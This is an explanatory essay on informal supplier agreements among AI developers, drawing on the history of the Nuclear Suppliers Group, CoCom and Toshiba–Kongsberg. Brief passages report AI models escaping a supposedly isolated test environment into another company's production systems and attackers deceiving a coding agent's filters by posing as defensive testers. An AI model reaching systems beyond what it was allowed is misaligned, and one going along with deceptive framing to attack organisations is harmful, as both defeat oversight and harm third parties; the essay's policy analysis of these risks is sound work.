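# Informal voluntary agreements among AI developers to restrict the release of sensitive models

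## What a suppliers' agreement is and what AI developers could hold back

In an informal agreement to restrict sensitive models, AI developers would agree among themselves, without a treaty or statute, which of their models to keep from general availability. A sensitive model is one that could enable serious harm if it were widely available, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Governments have used informal agreements to restrict other dangerous goods for decades. Four such groups of states operate today: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological technology, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Thirty countries belong to all four.

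Each of these is a supplier club, a small group of states or firms that can supply a sensitive good and agree informally on when not to supply it. Members meet to agree on guidelines, which are non-binding common rules, usually with a list of the goods they cover. They decide by consensus, so any member can veto a decision. Each government then applies the guidelines through its own export controls, which are its legal powers to require a licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. When a company asks for a licence to sell a listed item to a buyer that causes concern, the government weighs the guidelines and refuses. No outside body makes it refuse, so the club depends almost entirely on self-restraint. The nuclear suppliers who began meeting in London in 1975 did not at first publish their guidelines.

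All this depends on there being few suppliers. An outsider, meaning a capable supplier that has not joined the agreement, can make a sale that the members refuse, in which case the members lose the sale without stopping the buyer.

A suppliers' club has far fewer powers than most treaty bodies. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security agreements. For the Wassenaar Arrangement, a suppliers' club, it lists annual meetings, decisions by consensus, and the power to coordinate policy and share good practice. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a treaty body, can send inspectors into any member state. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Not every treaty provides such powers, though. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal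 inspection process, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

*Why are some international agreements informal?*, by the political scientist Charles Lipson (1991), gives four reasons states choose informal agreements over treaties. Informal agreements are quicker to make, and they avoid ratification, which a legislature can refuse. They are also less visible, so a government risks less of its reputation, and members can later revise or renounce them. However, the promises are vaguer and easier to abandon. The article opens with an example from the last years of the Bretton Woods system of pegged exchange rates, when European central banks tacitly agreed not to convert their major dollar holdings into gold. Germany and France abandoned the agreement once they concluded that the United States was no longer keeping its own tacit promise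 to hold down inflation and avoid large external deficits. Tacit agreements rarely specify what counts as a breach, so each side could think the other had broken the agreement first.

These reasons do not all apply equally to companies. Speed and flexibility probably matter even more to a developer that releases a new model every few months. Companies have no need to avoid ratification, since a chief executive can commit a company without a vote in parliament. Low visibility is more of a problem for companies, because they are subject to courts in a way that states mostly are not.

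A supplier club also differs from a binding contract in that courts don't enforce it. As Lipson notes, a party cannot walk away from a contract without facing legal penalties, and a judge can fill in what the contract left out, whereas an incomplete agreement between states stays incomplete. Regulation differs even more from a club, since a regulator can compel a company that never agreed to anything. A club more closely resembles a cartel, which is also a small group of suppliers that agree to hold something back. Cartels do this to raise the price, while supplier clubs do it to keep the good away from certain buyers. The two can look much alike from outside, particularly if prices rise anyway. Antitrust law, which covers agreements between competitors that restrain trade, is a problem for companies in a club but not for governments in one.

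### Ways of releasing a model

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each have a new model that finds flaws in widely used software and writes code to exploit them. A and B sell access to their models over the internet. C publishes its models for anyone to download and earns money from hosting and support. Each has to decide how widely to release its new model.

The most cautious choice is internal use only, where A's staff run the model on A's own products and fix the problems it finds. A then has no release to recall. But internal use does not guarantee containment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that regulators miss failures of this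 kind by focusing on the terms of public release. An agreement that covered only release would also miss them.

A could instead give selected users access, perhaps forty software makers and banks, so that they can repair flaws in their systems before attackers learn of them. A could close any of these accounts in a minute, but the users would keep what they had already learned, and a list of unrepaired flaws is dangerous in itself.

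A filtered public service widens access further by letting anyone send requests, while the developer's filters block the dangerous ones. Users can get round filters by lying. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state passed its work off to the company's coding agent as defensive security testing, then used the agent against roughly thirty organisations. Still, the developer can tighten the filters or switch the whole service off. Anthropic switched such a service off in June 2026, within hours of a US Commerce Department order concerning its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

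Publishing a model's weights is the one choice that nobody can reverse. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts weights with nuclear material, because no physical constraint limits copying once someone has access to the weights. Users of an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can also train its safeguards out. If C publishes its weights and regrets it a week later, it can delete its own files, but anyone who has downloaded the weights still has them. Theft has a similar effect whatever A had chosen, because a thief who copies A's weights can run the model and share it.

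### What counts as an export

A machine tool is clearly exported when it is shipped across a border. Whether a model has been exported depends on what the law treats as the thing exported, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three answers.

The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. In January 2025 the US government put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with those whose training took 10^26 computing operations or more, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. A control on weights would not affect most customers, because the weights stay on the developer's servers when customers use a model over the network. It would affect foreign employees, because US law treats giving controlled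 technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country.

The law could also apply to a model's outputs. If a model gives a foreign user instructions for building a cyberweapon, those instructions are arguably controlled information, even though the model itself was not transferred.

The broadest answer is that any foreign access to the running model counts. US export controls have not traditionally covered software that foreigners use remotely, and Rozenshtein says this is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them. The Commerce Department then extended the controls itself in June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes that action as the first to cover both models and the provision of access to them. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so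 it cut off all of them, including Americans.

A club of developers would not need to settle the legal question. Its members could count any of these things as "supply" and could restrict it by kind of user instead of nationality. But they would have to state their choices. Otherwise, if developer A promised to hold its model back and then used it to answer the general public's queries about software flaws, developer B could not tell whether A had broken its promise.

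### What the developers could agree on

A, B and C would first need to agree which models count as sensitive. They could set a capability threshold, which covers any model that reaches a set score on a chosen test. The choice of test can decide which developers the agreement restricts. In July 2026 British and American government institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had scheduled its weights for publication that month. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on the target in any of 41 tasks built on recent flaws in a browser component, where the most capable closed models averaged 20. On a simulated company network it completed the whole intrusion once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. The assessors switched off the closed models' safeguards to find their full capability,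 which is what a capability threshold ought to measure. Kimi K3 would fall below a threshold of one success on the browser tasks but would meet a threshold of one completed intrusion in ten attempts. If C's model had a similar profile, C would probably propose the browser test.

A delay is easier to put in an agreement. The three might promise not to release the model generally until software makers have had it for ninety days, so that repairs come first. US developers already have a shorter arrangement with their government. According to CEPA, a think tank, a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary 30-day period for them to share their most advanced models. How useful a delay is depends on how fast other developers progress. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance roughly every eight months. At that rate,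 a newcomer would still need about 77% of the original computing power after ninety days, but only an eighth of it after two years. Ninety days may therefore be long enough to repair the worst flaws before newcomers catch up. Even if the three never released the model, a growing number of outsiders could build their own.

The developers could also keep a common list of permitted users. This needs a no-undercut rule, under which members promise not to supply a buyer with something another member has refused to that buyer, at least without consulting that member. Otherwise, a buyer refused by one developer could ask another. But the rule requires members to tell each other whom they have refused, and rivals do not normally share such information.

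A ban on publishing weights would deal with the irreversible case directly, but C would have to give up its business model while A and B gave up nothing. Companies have already divided roughly along this line. In July 2026, amid reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a joint statement defending open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models create single points of failure. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the leading closed-model developers were not among the original signatories, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were making their own case about Chinese models in Washington that week. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that restricting access can reduce safety overall. A ban could still be right, but this suggests that some of the companies a club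 would need have both a commercial reason and a security argument for staying out.

The least demanding term is notice, which requires each developer to tell the others before it releases a sensitive model, and perhaps to share its test results, but not to hold anything back. Notice would give A a chance to object before C publishes. A release without notice would also be a clear breach, whereas breaches of most informal agreements are harder to establish. The drawback is that developers would have to reveal their launch dates, which are valuable information to competitors.

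### Export-control clubs as a pattern for AI

Several writers have considered the state clubs as a model, mostly for controlling chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests the Wassenaar Arrangement as a possible starting point for controls on computing power where binding agreements are not yet feasible, but adds that any such scheme would have to become much stronger. Wasil and colleagues include Wassenaar among their cases but conclude that any international AI agreement will probably need effective verification, which counts against clubs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only states with certified AI regulation should be able to import advanced chips. He points out that the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the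 AI supply chain have one to three. This concentration is encouraging for a chip club but less relevant to finished models, which more companies can make and anyone with the weights can copy.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz reports the criticism that a club of advanced states tends to deepen the divide between members and non-members, which critics also say of the nuclear regime. Another criticism is that non-state actors play a large part in AI research and development. Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful by showing what will not transfer from the nuclear domain to AI.

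Developers have also taken up the idea. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which relied on anonymous sources, reports that at the G7 summit in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted international cooperation to include structured access to frontier models. Leaders at the summit also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* describes as a way for allied nations or companies to gain access to the most advanced American systems.

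These proposals are for clubs of states, in which governments restrict exports by licensing the exporters. The members of a developers' club are the exporters themselves. Suppose an unknown security firm abroad asks developer A for unfiltered access to A's flaw-finding model. In a state club, A's government refuses the licence. A loses the sale, but the government loses comparatively little and can punish A if it sells anyway. In a developers' club, A has to turn away its own customer and bears the whole loss. If developer B then takes the customer, A can't deny B a licence or punish it, but it can complain to B or start selling too.

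## The nuclear suppliers' London Club and its unpublished guidelines

In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had sold it, and the United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history drawn largely from British government files, the reactor came without safeguards, partly because Canada agreed to the sale before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed. Safeguards are the agency's inspections and accounting checks, meant to reveal whether a buyer is diverting material to weapons. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a collection of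 US records from the National Security Archive. Within a year seven supplier states were meeting privately in London to prevent a repeat. They became known as the London Club, which later became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

### The treaty committee and its gaps

Exporters already had a forum, the Zangger Committee. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids its members to export nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply. The treaty did not define those words, so from 1971 a group of exporters met in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on what they covered. The committee drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers the requirement for safeguards. The committee was informal and its decisions did not legally bind its members, but they were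 interpreting a commitment they had already made in a treaty, whereas the London Club had no treaty basis.

The treaty also limited the committee. Its terms covered equipment and material but not technology, so the list left out the know-how for enrichment and reprocessing, the two routes to bomb material. Enrichment concentrates the fissile part of uranium, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and did not take part in the committee. According to the National Security Archive, US officials warned two months before India's test that other exporters might ignore the trigger list if they thought France would undercut them by selling without safeguards. Charles Van Doren, a senior US official, later told the British that it might have been wiser not to tie the committee's conclusions to the treaty.

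### What the founders wanted

In August 1974 Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a large, publicised conference and a low-visibility meeting of the most advanced nuclear states, and he chose the meeting. He wanted other countries to share the work of stopping proliferation, and said he was reluctant to have the United States "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote". Washington invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany, and proposed that suppliers require safeguards on what they sold, use special restraint with enrichment and reprocessing, and set strict conditions for unstable regions.

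France mattered most, because West Germany would attend only if all the key suppliers did, and Japan was also unlikely to join without France. French officials feared being isolated at the meetings or accused by other countries of joining a cartel of nuclear "haves". They insisted that the club decide by consensus, that its decisions not apply to contracts already signed, and that its meetings be confidential. Kissinger accepted all three terms a week before the first meeting on 25 April 1975. French officials predicted that the outcome would be the lowest common denominator, and George Vest, the State Department official handling the talks, agreed that this was the nature of such activities. France could set the terms because the club would have been close to useless without it. A developer whose absence would make an AI agreement pointless would have similar bargaining power.

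Among the other founders, the Soviet Union was not yet a major exporter, but it had co-sponsored the NPT and followed its norms. Britain chaired the meetings and, according to Stewart, wanted guidelines that would not affect its status as a nuclear-weapon state or burden its nuclear industry. Canada, whose reactor India had used, wanted full-scope safeguards, which became the main dispute.

If a country with five nuclear plants buys a sixth, inspectors under ordinary safeguards check only the new plant and the material that passes through it. Under full-scope safeguards they check all six, so the buyer cannot run a weapons programme in the other five. France objected that requiring full-scope safeguards amounted to imposing the obligations of a treaty that France had refused to sign. In July 1975 British officials believed that four of the seven suppliers favoured full-scope safeguards and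 that two more would accept them if France did. Under the consensus rule France's objection was enough to block them, and the guidelines that the seven agreed that November did not include them.

### Secrecy and publication

The members kept the guidelines unpublished for more than two years. NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear 'club' to plan control of technology*, a news report on one of the club's later London meetings, describes them as top secret and says officials did not at first admit that the group existed. France had made confidentiality a condition of its participation, and other members also worried about looking like a cartel. An earlier, secret group of Western suppliers had become public knowledge in the 1960s and upset states such as South Africa.

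In October 1975, before the members had finished the guidelines, the *Financial Times* published an account of the club's secret talks, and a British official complained that this could lead France to stop cooperating. Secrecy was also impractical, because nuclear companies could hardly comply with rules they had not seen. In September 1977 the members, by then fifteen, agreed to send the guidelines to the IAEA for publication. The State Department had been reluctant, partly because publication would show that the guidelines lacked full-scope safeguards, but it wanted to dispel talk in developing countries of a "secret cartel". Joseph Nye, the US official responsible for non-proliferation, had told the British that publication might also let France argue that the club's work was finished, and France did later resist further meetings.

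### What the guidelines required

The IAEA circulated the guidelines in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export*. Each of the fifteen governments sent the agency its own letter saying it had decided to follow the attached principles, and there was no joint agreement to sign. Some added qualifications. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland wrote that they did not yet have the laws to apply the rules on technology in full. Czechoslovakia and Poland promised more than the guidelines required by agreeing to supply only countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

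Suppose one of these governments wanted to let a company sell a reprocessing plant to a country without nuclear weapons. Its officials would first check the club's trigger list, which was based on the Zangger Committee's. The list covers reactors, reprocessing plants, enrichment equipment and bulk materials, such as more than 30 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite to one country in a year. The buyer's government would therefore have to give a formal assurance that it would not use the plant to make any nuclear explosive device. The word "any" covers peaceful explosives too, so a buyer could not use India's earlier argument that its device was peaceful.

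IAEA safeguards would then have to cover the plant and any copies of it. If the buyer built a second plant using the same type of process within an agreed period of at least twenty years, the suppliers would presume that it used the transferred technology, and the buyer could not rebut that presumption. The two governments would also agree on physical protection against theft. For example, anyone holding two kilograms or more of separated plutonium would have to keep it under guard and admit only people whose trustworthiness they had checked. The buyer could not pass the plant or its technology to a third country without the seller's consent, and the third country would have to give the same assurances as the buyer. For an enrichment plant, the buyer would also need consent to enrich uranium above 20%.

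These conditions apply once a supplier has decided to sell. The guidelines contain little about whether to sell at all, beyond a sentence that suppliers "should exercise restraint" in transferring sensitive facilities, technology and weapons-usable materials. They do not define restraint or name countries that should be refused. A supplier that did decide to sell was to encourage the buyer to accept a multinational plant, or one in which the supplier stayed involved, instead of a purely national one. The United States had wanted to make supplier involvement mandatory but met strong opposition. Members also agreed to consult each other on sensitive cases "as each deems appropriate", and any change to the guidelines needed unanimous consent.

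### Two sales and American pressure

France and West Germany had each begun arranging a sensitive sale before the guidelines existed, and the French term about existing contracts left both sales largely outside the club's scope. The United States therefore argued about the sales with each government separately.

In the larger sale, agreed on 27 June 1975, West Germany was to provide Brazil with eight nuclear power plants, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, according to DW. Brazil had not joined the NPT. Every facility West Germany delivered would have been under IAEA supervision, but the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *German Nuclear Export Policy and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* explains that Washington feared Brazil would copy the technology at a secret site. In the months before the signing, American officials asked Bonn to reconsider. In the State Department's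 *Telegram 69772 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, they acknowledged that West Germany had tried and failed to get safeguards on all of Brazil's nuclear activities, and suggested that it at least keep joint ownership of the sensitive plants. The State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany* also records the argument that other suppliers would come under commercial pressure to offer sensitive technology as a "sweetener" for reactor sales.

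West Germany signed the agreement with Brazil anyway. In January 1977 the new US vice-president, Walter Mondale, asked Bonn to suspend it for review, and the Wilson Center reports that both the Germans and the Brazilians reacted badly. The agreement has remained in force for fifty years. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center credits the Americans with using the club to establish that suppliers should treat later transfers of this kind with extreme caution and discuss them in advance. But it is doubtful that this norm held in the first few months. On 4 July 1976, eight months after the club agreed its guidelines, West Germany signed a very similar agreement with Iran, and the Wilson Center's *West Germany's Secret Nuclear Assistance to Iran* describes Bonn as willing to export sensitive technology there in secret.

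France had agreed to build a reprocessing plant for Pakistan at Chashma, and in March 1976 Kissinger wrote to the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, about the sale. Sauvagnargues replied that it was in keeping with the London principles and that he saw no reason not to sign that week. The State Department's *France, 1973–1976* also records his complaint that the campaign against French nuclear exports was "tendentious". He was probably right that the sale complied with the guidelines, since Pakistan had accepted safeguards and nobody had defined the restraint the guidelines called for.

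Within a year France had changed its mind. *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023) summarises a British report from early 1977, which found that the French were willing to cancel but that Pakistan was unlikely to agree before its March election. Canada had already cut off nuclear exports to Pakistan. Stewart writes that France told Pakistan of its decision that March, although the final break came in 1978. By then, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011), French diplomats had concluded that Pakistan wanted the plant only to make plutonium for weapons. The plant at Chashma remained an "empty shell" for decades after the French left.

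American pressure clearly played a part. The United States had some leverage because it supplied France with highly enriched uranium, and President Jimmy Carter had promised before taking office to block the sale. Pakistan's leader, General Zia, attributed the cancellation to US pressure. US officials were anxious not to take credit in public. Dawn's *US lobbied to stop Pakistan nuclear drive* reports that one warned it would "severely embarrass" the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, if he seemed to be responding to the Americans. Giscard also had his own reasons, since he worried more about proliferation than his predecessors had. The two influences are hard to separate because France has closed its nuclear records to researchers. In any case, the club's own procedures contributed little. France gave up a sale that the guidelines permitted, after two years of private argument with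 an ally.

### The dormant years

The full club did not meet for more than thirteen years after September 1977. The members were still divided over full-scope safeguards, which the Carter administration now supported and France and West Germany opposed. France thought further meetings would revive complaints from developing countries. Carter had also turned his attention to reprocessing, and his administration launched an international study of nuclear fuel cycles. Nye later told Stewart that the study had put off the question of full-scope safeguards indefinitely.

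Pakistan had found a way around the trigger list. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist, had taken centrifuge designs from the European enrichment consortium URENCO. To build the machines, Pakistan bought dual-use goods, which the list did not cover. One of these was the inverter, which controls the supply of electricity to motors. Inverters are common in industry, but those that run at particularly high frequencies can drive enrichment centrifuges. An AI agreement that listed only models built for hacking would leave a similar gap, since a general-purpose model might also be used to hack.

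Britain had information about Pakistan's interest in inverters as early as 1976. It began to control inverter exports only in late 1978, after officials had argued over the cost to ordinary trade, and by then at least one shipment had left. Because the club was not meeting, British diplomats approached other governments one at a time, starting with the five they believed made inverters. The United States sent its own warning to twelve governments in November 1978, the first of about 300 diplomatic protests over three years. A West German official replied that his country's controls were more than adequate, but Pakistan had already bought dual-use technology there. A month later the CIA warned that Pakistan might succeed in acquiring the main components it lacked.

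Stewart argues that controls on dual-use goods would have developed more systematically if the club had kept meeting. This seems likely, though the British had other reasons for avoiding the club. They did not want the Soviet Union to exploit the issue in Pakistan, and France preferred informal approaches. When Britain sought wider controls on centrifuge components in 1981, it went to the Zangger Committee, which had more members, drew its authority from a treaty and was harder to accuse of discrimination.

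### Revival, denial notices and the no-undercut rule

The 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme that had relied on dual-use imports. That March the club met in The Hague. A working group spent nine months drafting a dual-use list, and the members adopted it in 1992 with separate guidelines. They also agreed at last to require full-scope safeguards for significant new exports to states without nuclear weapons. The discovery in Iraq prompted this requirement, but France's decision to join the NPT had removed the main obstacle to it. The members still could not agree to go beyond "restraint" for enrichment and reprocessing. By June 1993 the club had 29 members, according to *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023), a summary from another British file.

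The 1992 arrangements included at least one meeting a year and a system of denial notices. When a member refuses a licence for an item on the dual-use list, it tells the others what it refused and to whom. Under the no-undercut rule, another member that receives an order for essentially the same item from the same buyer should consult the first before approving it. If this system had existed in 1978, Britain could have refused to license the inverters for Pakistan and notified the other members, who would have known to consult it before selling any. A member may still approve a sale after consulting, but it can no longer claim that it did not know about the refusal, and a government that refuses a sale has less reason to fear that a competitor will get the order.

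The rule depends on notices arriving before the buyer tries another supplier. By 1994, members were concerned enough about delays to start moving the system to computers.

### Consensus after 2004

In 2008 the club exempted India from its most important rule. The 1992 agreement barred members from selling India reactors because India had not joined the NPT and kept some of its nuclear facilities outside safeguards. The United States requested the exemption because it wanted civilian nuclear trade with India. At a meeting in August, several members, including Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland, objected that the proposal had too few conditions. Any one of them could have blocked it. On 6 September, after three days of intense American diplomacy, they all accepted it in return for India's pledges not to spread sensitive technology and to keep to its voluntary moratorium on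 nuclear tests.

China has used its veto more stubbornly. India sought to join the club in 2016 with support from the United States, Russia, Britain and France. China blocked it, arguing that if India could enter without signing the NPT, Pakistan, which had applied that May, should be able to as well. Neither has joined, and the club still has 48 members. The nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs reported in 2024 that several other supplier states, including some that had officially supported India, did not want to admit either country at that point, but that nothing could happen until India and China reached an agreement. India can buy from members but has no vote on their rules. The formal veto was the same in 2008 and 2016, but the small states faced pressure from Washington that China could ignore.

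The consensus rule has also protected a member that strained the guidelines. When China joined in 2004, it was already committed to building reactors for Pakistan at Chashma, near the abandoned French plant. Pakistan does not have full-scope safeguards, but the 1992 agreement allowed members to honour existing contracts. France had insisted on a similar exception in 1975, when it refused to let new rules apply to old contracts. China later agreed to supply two more reactors at Chashma and maintained that its earlier commitments covered them, which the United States disputed. It then built two larger ones near Karachi. The other members could complain, but any collective decision against the sales would have needed China's agreement.

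### The cartel complaint

Many buyers saw the club as a cartel of rich countries that wanted to keep nuclear technology to themselves. They had some reason to, since the guidelines of the 1970s applied only to sales to states without nuclear weapons, and the buyers had no part in writing them. In November 1975 the members discussed inviting customer countries, which they recognized could include India and Pakistan, but made no decision.

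The suppliers' reply to the charge that they were fixing the market is in the letters that accompanied the guidelines in 1978. Nearly all the governments wrote that they recognised the need to develop nuclear power, and all of them wanted to remove safeguards "from the field of commercial competition". VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* likewise describes the guidelines as a way to help legitimate trade. On this account, the members would still compete on price and quality, but no longer by offering the weakest safeguards. This is a fair answer, since they went on competing hard for reactor sales. However, the suppliers were conceding that they had agreed not to compete on one term of the sale, and buyers who wanted looser terms were bound to object.

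Some critics made the opposite complaint. In the *Daily Mirror*, the journalist John Pilger attacked the members as salesmen who met in secret to profit from the means of making nuclear weapons. Both sets of critics could check the guidelines once they were published, but the members had still written them.

### How much proliferation the club prevented

The founders did not expect the club to stop a determined state. Vest told Kissinger that the 1975 guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop countries from developing nuclear capabilities on their own. When the Americans tried to block Pakistan's purchases a few years later, they hoped at best to delay its programme and raise its costs.

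Pakistan still built nuclear weapons and tested them in 1998. The cancellation of the French plant denied it one source of plutonium, but it had already started work on enrichment, and the trigger list did not cover many of the parts it needed. The National Security Archive concludes that the British campaign on inverters was probably too little and too late. Export controls may well have delayed Pakistan, but the declassified records do not establish by how much, or how much of any delay resulted from the club rather than from American and British pressure on individual governments.

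There is better evidence that the club changed what its members sold. After 1992 most of them refused to supply India with reactors. Russia was an exception, and Stewart reports that it was supplying India with enriched uranium and a power plant in 1994. The United States would not have worked so hard for an exemption in 2008 if the members had been ignoring the rule. But India had tested a bomb before the club existed, and it tested several more in 1998, while the rule was in force.

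## CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States and its allies started a supplier club, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It began work in Paris in January 1950, twenty-five years before the London Club first met, and lasted until March 1994. By the late 1980s Japan and nearly all of NATO belonged to it.

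CoCom had no treaty. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), a law review article, describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" whose decisions were recommendations to member governments. The members kept its procedures secret, partly to deny the Soviet Union information and partly to protect themselves from political opposition at home. CoCom had about a dozen staff and an annual budget of roughly $500,000, and its members held no high-level meeting between its founding and 1982.

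CoCom's members agreed on three lists: nuclear items, munitions, and dual-use industrial goods. They did not publish the lists, but much of the content appeared in national export rules. Only 124 of the 214 categories on the US list matched CoCom's, so American exporters faced many restrictions that their foreign competitors did not.

If a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to a Soviet factory and the French government favoured the sale, the government asked CoCom for an exception. The other members had eighteen days to decide, plus two weeks if they could not agree, and any one of them could veto the sale. Governments could decide for themselves on the less sensitive items, roughly half of the industrial list, but everything else was subject to the veto. The nuclear suppliers have never had a veto over each other's exports.

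The veto worked only if governments submitted their sales. In 1976 an American manufacturer, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry. It then found that France was already supplying similar machines and asked CoCom for an exception. CoCom refused, because France had never sought approval for its own sales and would not admit to them. The Soviet Union still got its presses, but Cyril Bath, which had followed the rules, lost the order. Wrubel writes that the United States overlooked its allies' evasions in this period because it feared that pressure would break up CoCom.

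### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

In the most damaging known breach, the exporters deceived their own governments. The Soviet Union had learned from an American spy ring that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. In 1980 a Soviet trading organisation sought machines that could cut quieter propellers. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Kongsberg Trade, part of a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, agreed to supply the computers to control the machines.

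King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that Toshiba Machine supplied four milling machines for $17.4 million under an April 1981 contract, and sold four smaller ones for $10.7 million in 1983. Each of the first four was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller thirty feet across.

CoCom prohibited the sale to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement. The large machines had nine. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that they had two and were for an electric power utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its computers were for this simpler model. Because the machines as described were not on CoCom's list, both ministries approved the exports without having to ask it for an exception. The smaller machines had five axes, and Toshiba Machine disguised them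 as drilling machines. An American law firm hired by Toshiba later found that the top level of Toshiba Machine had authorised the sales, according to The Christian Science Monitor. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, the firm's report also described silenced whistle-blowers and burned records.

The sale stayed hidden for about three years. TIMEWELL's *Export control violation case studies*, a company's compliance guide, dates the first shipments to December 1982 and says a former trading-house employee wrote to CoCom's chair in December 1985. Japanese officials gave a similar account, saying that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager demanded money for his silence and wrote the letter when nobody paid. The Pentagon maintained that it had deduced the sale from a series of clues. MITI at first believed the companies. According to TIMEWELL, the ministry interviewed those involved ten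 times and reported in March 1986 that it had found no clear grounds for suspicion. MITI opened a full investigation only after the United States raised the matter in December 1986, and Toshiba Machine then admitted that the machines had nine axes.

This is a long time for such conspicuous goods to go undetected. Engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips to the Soviet Union over eighteen months to install the machines. A developer that secretly gave a customer unfiltered access to a model would leave far fewer visible signs.

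It is unclear how much harm the sale did. One Pentagon official estimated that it saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development and would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion in new anti-submarine work. King's College London cites claims ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that US officials contradicted each other on whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale.

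### How three governments punished the firms

CoCom could not impose penalties, so punishment was left to national governments. In May 1987 Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year. King's College London puts the cost at over $100 million, more than three times the value of the two contracts. A Japanese court later convicted the company and two of its executives. Toshiba's chairman and president both resigned, although Wrubel found no evidence that the parent company had known of the sale. Japan also raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five. According to the National Academies, a 1987 change in the law let MITI restrict exports for international security reasons, when previously it could do so only for economic ones.

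Norway closed Kongsberg Trade and charged its manager with giving false information to the licensing authorities. The sale had stayed hidden for longer than the two-year time limit for prosecuting export violations, and Norway also proposed extending that limit to ten years.

The United States had no legal authority over the sale, because the sellers were foreign and the machines contained no American technology. But Toshiba made about a tenth of its sales in the United States, and Congress threatened to cut them off. Some members of the House smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and the Senate voted to ban imports from both corporate groups for two to five years. The Reagan administration objected that other countries might retaliate and allies might become reluctant to take part in CoCom. A government paper in the CIA's files argued that the most effective remedy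 was for Japan, Norway and the other members to improve their own controls. American companies also lobbied against the ban, because many depended on Toshiba's products. Apple, for instance, bought a printer that only Toshiba made.

The sanctions that followed in December 1988 were narrower. The order in the National Archives' *Executive Orders* barred the US government from buying from either group for three years, but banned imports only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trade. The import ban expired in December 1991, according to the Federal Register (1996). Congress also provided for similar sanctions in future cases. The law, as published on CustomsMobile, extends them to a violator's parent company and affiliates if the violation seriously harms the strategic balance of forces.

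CoCom's members therefore enforced an informal agreement through formal means. Japan and Norway had written its restrictions into law, so a company that lied to an official to evade them committed an offence. The United States could also penalize the sellers because they needed its market.

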